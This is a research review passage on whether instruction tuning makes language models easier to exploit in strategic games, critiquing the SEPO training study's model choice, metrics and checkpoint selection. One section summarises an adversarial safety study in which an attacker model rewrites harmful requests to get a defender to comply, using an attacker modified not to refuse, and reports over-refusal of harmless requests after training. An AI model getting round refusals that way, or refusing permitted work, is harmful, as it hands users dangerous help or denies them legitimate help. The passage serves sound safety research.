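A pattern inside a network may have no effect on its output, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the model's activations directly. They had earlier found a direction in the residual stream that separates two kinds of prompt, by taking the difference between the average layer-22 activations for each kind. Adding a multiple of this direction at three layers moved the tuned 8B model from 99.5 percent "Defect" to 97 percent "Cooperate". The larger additions also turned the model's text into nonsense, so they are poor evidence about its normal behaviour.

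A gentler test replaced only the part of the residual stream that lies along this direction, at one layer and for the last word of the prompt. As the replacement value went from −30 to +30, the share of "Cooperate" answers rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 percent, and the text stayed fluent. The same replacement along random directions had erratic effects.

This is good evidence that the direction can control the readout, but it isn't known exactly what the direction represents or how to find it again. Repeating the extraction on three new sets of prompts gave three nearly identical directions that had almost nothing in common with the original, and setting the values along them had much less effect. All these interventions were on the tuned model, so they don't show that tuning created the correction in the last layer.

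The effect also depends on wording. When the prompt replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the late rise disappeared. The three larger tuned models, which had cooperated in every round with the original words, cooperated between 36 and 52 percent of the time. The 8B model defected when the game was named, but cooperated in about half of all rounds when the same payoffs and action words were presented as an unnamed task. Tuning may therefore have changed only how the models respond to a famous game, which would be little protection in an unfamiliar negotiation.

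The larger models, Llama 3 70B and two Qwen models, were not very exploitable despite full cooperation between copies. Each also played 50-round matches against the 8B model, which almost always defects. Judging from the published distances from equilibrium, the larger models cooperated in at most two or three of the 50 rounds on average. They started by cooperating and quickly stopped. The study didn't run their base versions in actual games, so it can't show whether they learned to stop from tuning or from pre-training.

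### Predicting people is not playing

Shapira and colleagues have by far the largest set of pairs, but they measured how well models predict people's decisions, not how well models play. They gave each model the rules of a game, the participant's role and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They compared these probabilities with about 10,000 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

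The table counts the pairs in which each version's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. It leaves out pairs in which a model put too little probability on the available decisions or both models predicted poorly.

| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries, with no opponent | 28 | 62 |

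Prompt format explains only part of the result for longer games. The base version still won five times as often as the instruction-tuned version when both were given plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both were given the chat template.

The change also happens within single games. In the first round of bargaining, the tuned model was better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the tuned model in 4. Base models seem to capture how people react to each other, for instance by retaliating, while tuned models seem to describe what a sensible person would do before any interaction.

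In the one-shot games, the tuned models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium probabilities, compared with 0.28 for the base models. This is the result most closely related to exploitability, and it fits the idea that tuning moves models towards textbook answers.

But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily make a model harder to exploit. For example, if a player should choose the first action with probability 0.4 in one game and 0.6 in another, a model that chooses it with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 has a perfect correlation with equilibrium but is almost completely predictable. A model that chooses it half the time in both games is much harder to exploit, even though it has no correlation with equilibrium. In games where one action is always best, moving towards equilibrium does protect a player, but correlation doesn't measure how far a model has moved.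 Measuring exploitability would require a best-response calculation for each game, using the study's probabilities.

### When tuning helps and when it hurts

Together, these studies suggest that the effect of instruction tuning depends on what protects a player from exploitation. In games where a player needs to be unpredictable, tuning makes a model easier to exploit because it concentrates probability on one answer. The same concentration can help in games where a player needs to refuse one-sided cooperation, provided the favoured answer is the safe one.

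This is an inference, and its first half is better supported than its second. The evidence for the first half comes from actual games in one model family and sampling tasks in several others, with a control that changes only the weights. The evidence for the second half comes from an internal readout from one small model and correlations from a study of prediction. No study described here measures how much a base model and its tuned versions each lose against a persistent defector.

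One argument against the second half is that preference training rewards agreeableness, which could make a model forgive too easily. *Coopshift* (2026) provides relevant evidence from actual play, although for this test it compares the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning with later ones and leaves out the base. In a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a volunteer's dilemma, the later checkpoints cooperated more on average when they played once and less when they played repeatedly. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated less in both cases. That counts against the idea that later tuning simply makes models more generous. But in other games the direction of the change varied between lineages, and a model that cooperates less isn't necessarily harder to exploit, as Llama 3.3 70B showed in Affonso's games.

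A fairly small experiment could do much to separate the effects of pre-training and instruction tuning. OLMo-2 has four public checkpoints, from the base to the final model. If a model's move depends only on the previous round, the prisoner's dilemma has five situations to test: the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With 12 versions of each prompt to balance labels and order, each checkpoint needs 60 prompts, or 240 in all. Researchers can read the probabilities of one-word answers directly and check them against a sample of written replies. The prompts should be identical for all four checkpoints and use neutral labels as well as "cooperate" and "defect".

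If cooperation after an opponent's defection rises from the base to the final checkpoint, the second half of the inference is wrong, at least for that lineage. If cooperation falls only when the prompt uses the game's familiar wording, tuning has taught the model about a famous game rather than about being exploited. The first half would be wrong if tuned models from other families lost no more than their base models at rock-paper-scissors when given the same prompts.

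## Choosing models for a safety training study

If opponents can hardly exploit a model before training, even a good method for teaching it to resist exploitation will appear to do nothing. The study by Arumugam and colleagues shows how much the choice of model can matter. They used the same method to train Google's Gemma 4 E4B-it and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B in five games, and it lowered exploitability in only five of the ten model-game combinations.

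### How the training works

Their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), rewards a model for its payoff and subtracts three penalties:

score = payoff − a × exploitability − b × collusion − c × external harm

Exploitability is how far adversarial opponents finish ahead of the model. The collusion penalty is for harmful coordination, such as two bidders in an auction keeping their bids low, and the last penalty is for costs that fall on others. The weights differ by game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a is 2.4, b is 1.0 and c is 1.8. Kuhn poker has only the exploitability penalty, with a weight of 1.5, because players in a zero-sum game can't gain by colluding.

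Each part of the score has its own pool of scripted opponents.

| Game | Opponents for the payoff | Adversaries for exploitability | Partners for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 8 rounds | Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version, a grim strategy, a mixed strategy | One always defects, one alternates | Always cooperates |
| Auction, 6 rounds | Four moderate bidders | Always bids high | Always bids low |
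| Negotiation over 10 points | Demand 5, demand 6, demand 8, concede | Demand 7, demand 8 | Demands 5 |
| Negotiation over items | Fair, tit-for-tat, conceding | One demands everything, one demands all of its two favourite items | Fair |
| Kuhn poker, 6 hands | Near-equilibrium, cautious, aggressive | Near-equilibrium, always bets | None |

Arumugam and colleagues describe the pools of adversaries and ordinary opponents as disjoint, but two adversaries appear in both. More seriously, they use the same adversaries to set the penalty during training and to measure exploitability afterwards, so a model can get a good score by learning to handle one or two scripts. The paper lists payoff against unfamiliar opponents as a metric but doesn't report it in the results tables.

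Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates scripted players, whose moves come with short templated explanations. The model then plays the games itself, and reinforcement learning makes a choice more likely if it scored better than the model's other attempts. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

### Results in the five games

The table gives exploitability at each stage, taken from the paper's appendix. Lower is better, and the scales differ between games.

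| Game | Model | Starting checkpoint | After supervised fine-tuning | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Negotiation over 10 points | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| Negotiation over 10 points | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
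| Negotiation over items | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Negotiation over items | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

Compared with the starting checkpoint, exploitability fell in five rows, rose in four and stayed the same in one. In the negotiation over 10 points, a researcher would have concluded from Gemma alone that the method makes models easier to exploit, and from Qwen alone that it solves the problem.

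The main text reports that game only for Qwen and the negotiation over items only for Gemma. The less favourable results are in an appendix. Arumugam and colleagues explain that Gemma had nothing to improve in that game and that Qwen could not reliably follow the answer format in the negotiation. Both are good reasons to leave a model out, but researchers have to apply them before they see the results. By the same standard, Gemma had almost nothing to improve in the negotiation either, since it started at 0.063.

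Gemma did benefit there in another way, because its payoff against ordinary opponents rose by 81 percent. These are the payoffs for the combinations in the main text:

| Game | Model | Starting checkpoint | After supervised fine-tuning | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 2.741 | 2.719 | 2.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 1.641 | 1.773 | 2.379 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.750 |
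| Auction | Qwen | 0.514 | 0.542 | 0.563 |
| Negotiation over 10 points | Qwen | 1.08 | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| Negotiation over items | Gemma | 6.04 | 7.05 | 10.93 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | −0.256 | 0.000 | 0.249 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.033 | −0.113 | −0.267 |

The paper also combines payoff and penalties into a "safety" score, but the published scores don't always follow from the other columns. After training, Gemma earned 0.249 a hand in Kuhn poker with no exploitability, and the other two penalties don't apply in that game. Its safety score should therefore be 0.249, but the paper lists −0.379, so the separate columns are easier to trust.

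Some of the difference between the two models could also come from how SEPO was run. According to the list of computing costs, Qwen had one joint run covering several games, while Gemma had a separate run for each game.

### Why Gemma could not improve in the prisoner's dilemma

The payoff gap at the end of a match is 5 points times the number of times the opponent defected minus the number of times the model did. Against an opponent who defects in all eight rounds, each round in which the model cooperates adds 5 points to the total gap, or 0.625 points to the average gap per round.

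| Exploitability | Rounds in which the model cooperates with a constant defector |
|---|---|
| 0.625 | 1 |
| 1.250 | 2 |
| 3.125 | 5 |
| 5.000 | 8 |

This table contains all the appendix figures for this game. Qwen appears to have cooperated with the defector in every round before fine-tuning, in five rounds after supervised fine-tuning, and in two after SEPO.

Gemma's 0.625 is the lowest score possible against this opponent for a player who opens with cooperation. Arumugam and colleagues write that Gemma did not converge towards tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat would also score 0.625. Headroom is the gap between a model's exploitability before training and the lowest value the measure allows for the desired behaviour. Gemma had none, so we can't tell from its flat result whether SEPO works.

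Training removed 3.75 of Qwen's 4.375 points of headroom, or 86 percent. Half of that improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's payoff against ordinary opponents also rose, which suggests that it didn't simply learn to defect, since a model that had would have earned only 1.5 a round against tit-for-tat.

Researchers should also be suspicious of exploitability scores below the floor, because the SEPO objective can reward a model for defecting first. Suppose a player defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Against tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting and each averages 2.5 points a round. This player never falls behind a constant defector, so it has no exploitability penalty and scores 2.5 before the other two penalties. Tit-for-tat earns 3 with the same partner but loses 2.4 × 0.625 = 1.5 to the exploitability penalty, leaving 1.5. An exploitability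 score of zero in this game would therefore be a warning sign.

### Doubts about Qwen's starting score

The reading above assumes that the evaluation of Qwen used only the constant defector. No model could average 5.000 a round against both listed adversaries, and the formula in the paper's method section can't produce that number.

Gemma's scores in the main results table do seem to cover both adversaries. They are 0.703 at the start, 0.828 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.703 after SEPO, which are the averages that 45, 53 and 45 surplus defections would give over 40 matches. The paper specifies 20 matches against each adversary, and 20 matches could not produce any of these averages. The two models' figures may therefore not be comparable.

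Qwen's figures are unlikely to be totals for a whole match. That would make its starting score the same as tit-for-tat's and leave it no room to improve either, but its relative score before training was −0.372, averaged over opponents on a scale from −1 to +1. Tit-for-tat and its forgiving version can never outscore an opponent, so the remaining opponents must have beaten Qwen by a wide margin. That fits a model that keeps cooperating after its opponent defects.

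Running the paper's code on a scripted player that always cooperates could settle the question. The code should return 5 if it uses only the defector, 3.75 if it averages over both adversaries, and 30 if it averages match totals over both.

Qwen's starting score may also depend on the limit on reply length. According to the model's official page, Qwen reasons before answering by default, and an example there allows replies of up to 81,920 tokens. Arumugam and colleagues allowed 256 tokens in their evaluations. They report that in the negotiation over items, Qwen wrote more than 1,000 tokens before committing to an answer, even after fine-tuning.

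When a reply contained no readable action, their software asked for a final one and took the most likely valid word. They report that this happened in only 3 to 9 percent of rounds. But the software could also have mistaken an action mentioned in unfinished reasoning for the model's choice, as it sometimes did with Qwen's offers in the negotiation. Answers in the training examples were under 220 characters, so fine-tuning may have helped Qwen partly by teaching it to answer before it reached the length limit. Retesting the starting checkpoint with a much longer limit would show how much of its weakness came from being cut off.

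### What a score of zero means in the other games

In the negotiation over 10 points, both players name a demand at the same time. Each gets what they asked for if the demands total 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. One adversary always demands 7 and the other always demands 8. Any deal leaves the model at least 4 points behind, so it can score zero only by never reaching a deal with either adversary.

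Arumugam and colleagues attribute Gemma's initial payoff gap of zero to its ability to work out the best reply, which is to demand whatever the opponent leaves. But that reply earns 3 against a demand of 7 and 2 against a demand of 8, which would give an average gap of 5, so Gemma must have been refusing these deals. Refusing could make sense against an opponent who might back down, but these adversaries never do. A player can guarantee 1 point by always demanding 1, so a model that gets nothing falls below its security level, even though a payoff gap of zero counts as perfect play.

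A gap of zero is just as ambiguous in the auction. Each bidder values the item at either 2 or 4, and the adversary always makes the high bid of 3. If the adversary wins every round, it gains 1 half the time and loses 1 the other half, so it averages zero. A model that never wins also earns zero, so there is no gap. The model's best reply is to bid high when the item is worth 4 to the model. The two then tie and split the surplus, which earns the model an average of 0.25 a round.

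This was the only game in which Qwen started out less exploitable than Gemma. Qwen's score started at 0.042 and was higher after each training stage, but the differences are small. With 20 matches of six rounds, luck alone gives the adversary's average winnings a standard error of about 0.09 if it wins every round. The paper reports standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05 for its exploitability scores. With either estimate, this is weak evidence that SEPO made Qwen more exploitable.

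In Kuhn poker, both models reached zero, and Arumugam and colleagues take Gemma's result as a sign that it learned the equilibrium strategy. But both adversaries can lose to a player with a serious weakness, such as one in the second seat who bets only with the king, calls a bet with the queen or king, and always folds the jack.

| First player | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Always bets | −1/3 |
| Plays an equilibrium strategy | −1/18 |
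| Best response | +1/6 |

Both adversaries in the pool lose to this player, so testing against the pool would reveal no weakness. The best response never bluffs, because the player calls too often, and it always bets with the king. It earns 2/9 of a chip more per hand than a perfect opponent would allow.

Qwen's results show that it wasn't playing an equilibrium strategy at the checkpoint where its measured exploitability was zero. It lost 0.267 chips a hand to its ordinary opponents at that checkpoint, while an equilibrium player loses at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) a hand on average, even in the worse seat. Luck over some 360 hands would typically account for only about 0.07 chips a hand.

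That checkpoint also came from step 75 of a 100-step run. By the end of the run, Qwen's exploitability was 0.847, higher than before training. Reporting the same score used to choose the checkpoint makes a method look better than it is. Researchers should choose a checkpoint on one set of games and score it on another.

### The effect of supervised fine-tuning

Arumugam and colleagues' figures show that supervised fine-tuning raised exploitability in five of the ten combinations, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. They nevertheless conclude that it "consistently degrades exploit resistance" in all games. All four negotiation results got worse, but in the other three games only Qwen's auction score got worse, and that change may be partly due to chance.

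A likely reason is which players the models were trained to imitate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 82 percent of the examples came from tit-for-tat, the grim strategy or constant defection, none of which keeps cooperating with a defector. In the negotiation over 10 points, most came from players who split evenly, looked for balance or conceded. The models seem to have learned whatever the examples showed, so fine-tuning doesn't inherently weaken resistance to exploitation.

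Even a good set of examples can include some that are worth removing. A model that copied the prisoner's dilemma examples exactly would cooperate with a constant defector for about 1.3 rounds out of eight, which gives a gap of roughly 0.83. More than half of this comes from the 13 percent of examples in which the player always cooperated or moved at random. Gemma scored 0.828 in the main table after this stage, though the match may be a coincidence, since that figure seems to include the second adversary. Removing the 13 percent would still have been an easy improvement.

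The damage in negotiation is also a reason to compare the whole method with the starting checkpoint rather than the fine-tuned version. The paper notes that SEPO cut Gemma's exploitability in the negotiation over items by 97 percent from the fine-tuned version's level. But fine-tuning had raised it from 0.063 to 6.031, so SEPO was mostly repairing that damage. Running SEPO without the fine-tuning stage would show whether that stage is worth having.

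### When training has nothing to learn from

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at the same round. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread

Suppose one attempt earns 3 points and another earns 1, and both receive an exploitability penalty of 12. Their rewards are −9 and −11, which average −10, so they differ from the average by +1 and −1. These differences would be the same without the penalty, so the penalty has no effect.

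Giving each attempt its own penalty can change which one training favours. Suppose the first attempt cooperated with a defector and gets a penalty of 12, while the second did not and gets none. The rewards are now −9 and 1, so training favours the second attempt.

Arumugam and colleagues are right about this, but the experiment they cite as confirmation tests something else, the difference between normalising rewards over whole matches and normalising them round by round. Both methods subtract an average, so a shared penalty cancels in either case. The experiment doesn't isolate whether the penalty varies between attempts, which is what matters.

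The experiment also had almost no room to show a reduction in exploitability, because the model was probably close to the floor before training began. Exploitability stayed at 0.33 with the first kind of normalisation, for which the paper gives an uncertainty of 0.02, and fell to 0.312 with the second. If the alternating adversary opens with a defection, tit-for-tat averages 0.3125 against the two adversaries, because it falls 0.625 behind the defector and finishes level with the alternator.

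For training to work, a model needs to vary its choices as well as have room to improve. If it cooperates in a given situation 99 percent of the time, two attempts will differ in only about 2 percent of cases, and four attempts will include a different choice in about 4 percent. (The paper gives two attempts per opponent in one place and four in another.) When all the attempts are the same, training has no basis for favoring one choice over another. Instruction-tuned models tend to be this predictable, so a very exploitable model can also be very hard to train. A pilot test should measure both a model's exploitability and how often it makes the safer choice at the temperature used in training.

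### What the starting checkpoints can show

Both starting checkpoints were already post-trained. Gemma's was instruction-tuned, and Qwen3.5-4B is also post-trained, although its name doesn't indicate this. Google DeepMind also released a pre-trained version of Gemma 4, and Qwen released Qwen3.5-4B-Base, but the study included neither, so we can't tell from its results whether Qwen's weakness came from pre-training or later tuning.

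Even a model with "Base" in its name may not be a perfect control. The pre-trained 4B version had some training on the chat template's markers, to make later fine-tuning easier. The page for the larger 9B base model describes it as pre-trained only but also lists post-training among its training stages. A user who wanted a clean base model asked the developers what this meant on Hugging Face, where the model is hosted. Researchers who need to be sure what training a model has had are better off with one such as OLMo-2, whose developer has released the checkpoint from every stage.

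### A safety study with Llama and Qwen

The choice of model also affected the outcome in a different kind of game. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning, and a defender should help only if the request is harmless. The attacker succeeds if it gets the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

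They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as defenders. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 69.9 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Helps with harmless requests, XSTest | 84.4 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| Attacks succeed, HarmBench | 25.0 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 4.7 |
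| Attacks succeed, Do Anything Now | 49.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 10.3 |

Judged on Qwen alone, the method looks like a large gain in safety with little downside. With Llama, the trained model refused almost a third of harmless requests in the first test, and the method gave little protection in the last. But Llama became slightly more helpful on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so even whether training made it overcautious depends on the test.

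These differences may come from the attackers or judges rather than the defenders. Qwen could also play the attacker, but the ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues replaced it in that role with a version modified not to refuse. They also used different judges for the two families. To find out whether the defender's family matters, a study would have to train both defenders against the same attacker and with the same judge.

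Another of their experiments is relevant to SEPO's fixed adversaries. When the attacker was trained only to write in the right format, and not to attack better, 16.6 percent of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the trained Qwen defender. When the attacker kept improving during training, 8.5 percent succeeded. A model may therefore learn more from an adversary that adapts than from a fixed script, although the experiment tested refusals, not play in a game with payoffs.

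### A procedure for choosing models

The first step is to measure every candidate in every game before training, with the prompts, settings and adversaries that the final evaluation will use. A model's result in one game may not hold in another. Before training, Qwen was the more exploitable of the two models in four of SEPO's games but the less exploitable in the auction. Measuring a model over 20 matches of the eight-round prisoner's dilemma against each of five adversaries takes 800 replies, which requires little compute compared with training. Researchers should also read some of the replies to check that the model finishes its answers.

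They then need to work out the lowest score a well-behaved player could get. In an n-round prisoner's dilemma against a constant defector, this is 5/n points a round for a player who opens with cooperation. If a model already has the lowest score, researchers can look for another weakness, for instance by adding an adversary that defects only near the end. A model with the lowest score against two scripted opponents may still lose badly to a trained exploiter.

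The headroom a model needs depends on how much results vary between training runs. Suppose exploitability after training has a standard deviation of 0.5 points a round across seeds. With five seeds, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.8 points. A model with less headroom than that can't give a convincing positive result, however good the method is.

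For each game, a study should include at least one model with high exploitability and one with low. The highly exploitable model shows whether the method can fix a weakness, and the other shows whether it does damage, as in the negotiation over 10 points, where Gemma went from 0 to 2. The same family doesn't need to play the same role in every game.

A study of how tuning affects models also needs both the base and tuned versions of each model. If the question is only whether a method can make deployed models safer, tuned models are enough, and testing more model families or seeds is a better use of computing time.

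It is important to train each model with several seeds, which help distinguish bad luck from a method that doesn't suit the model. Advantage Alignment, for example, worked in most runs on Qwen 2.5 but broke down in all three on Olmo 3. Extra seeds add processor time, though. SEPO's run for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma took 6 hours, so five seeds would have taken 30, while the whole study took about 116.

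The results should include each model's payoff with partners who reciprocate, so that a model that always defects isn't mistaken for a well-behaved control. Piche and colleagues similarly report what players earn together alongside how well they resist greedy agents. Researchers should also set aside some adversaries for the final test and decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint.

### Does choosing exploitable models inflate the effect?

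Choosing models because they are easy to exploit can make a study's results look more impressive than they are. If researchers test many models and pick the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because measurement error helped to put the model first. Suppose that ten models are all exploitable by exactly 1 point a round and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.3 on average. When the researchers test that model again, its score will fall back to about 1, and they could mistake this for an improvement of almost a quarter.

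Researchers can keep luck in the selection from adding to the measured effect by using one set of games to choose the model and a new set to measure its starting point. As a further check, they can run a copy of the model without the safety training through the same tests at the end of the study.

A large effect on an exploitable model can still mislead readers who expect the same gain from other models. Qwen's improvement in the prisoner's dilemma is evidence of what SEPO does for models that keep cooperating with defectors, but it is weak evidence of what SEPO would do for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely cooperates after a defection.

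The study should therefore report each model's results separately, with the starting score next to the final one. An average effect would depend on how many exploitable models the study happened to include. Dividing each improvement by the headroom makes models easier to compare, but it is misleading when the headroom is tiny. Gemma's rise from 0.063 to 0.141 in the negotiation over items would count as a deterioration of 124 percent, even though an opponent would gain only 0.078 points more.

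Choosing models at random would avoid the selection effect, but many of them might already have almost no exploitability for training to reduce, and the study would then need far more training runs to learn the same thing. Random selection makes sense for estimating the average benefit across the models people use. For an early test of whether a training method works at all, deliberately including an exploitable model is better.
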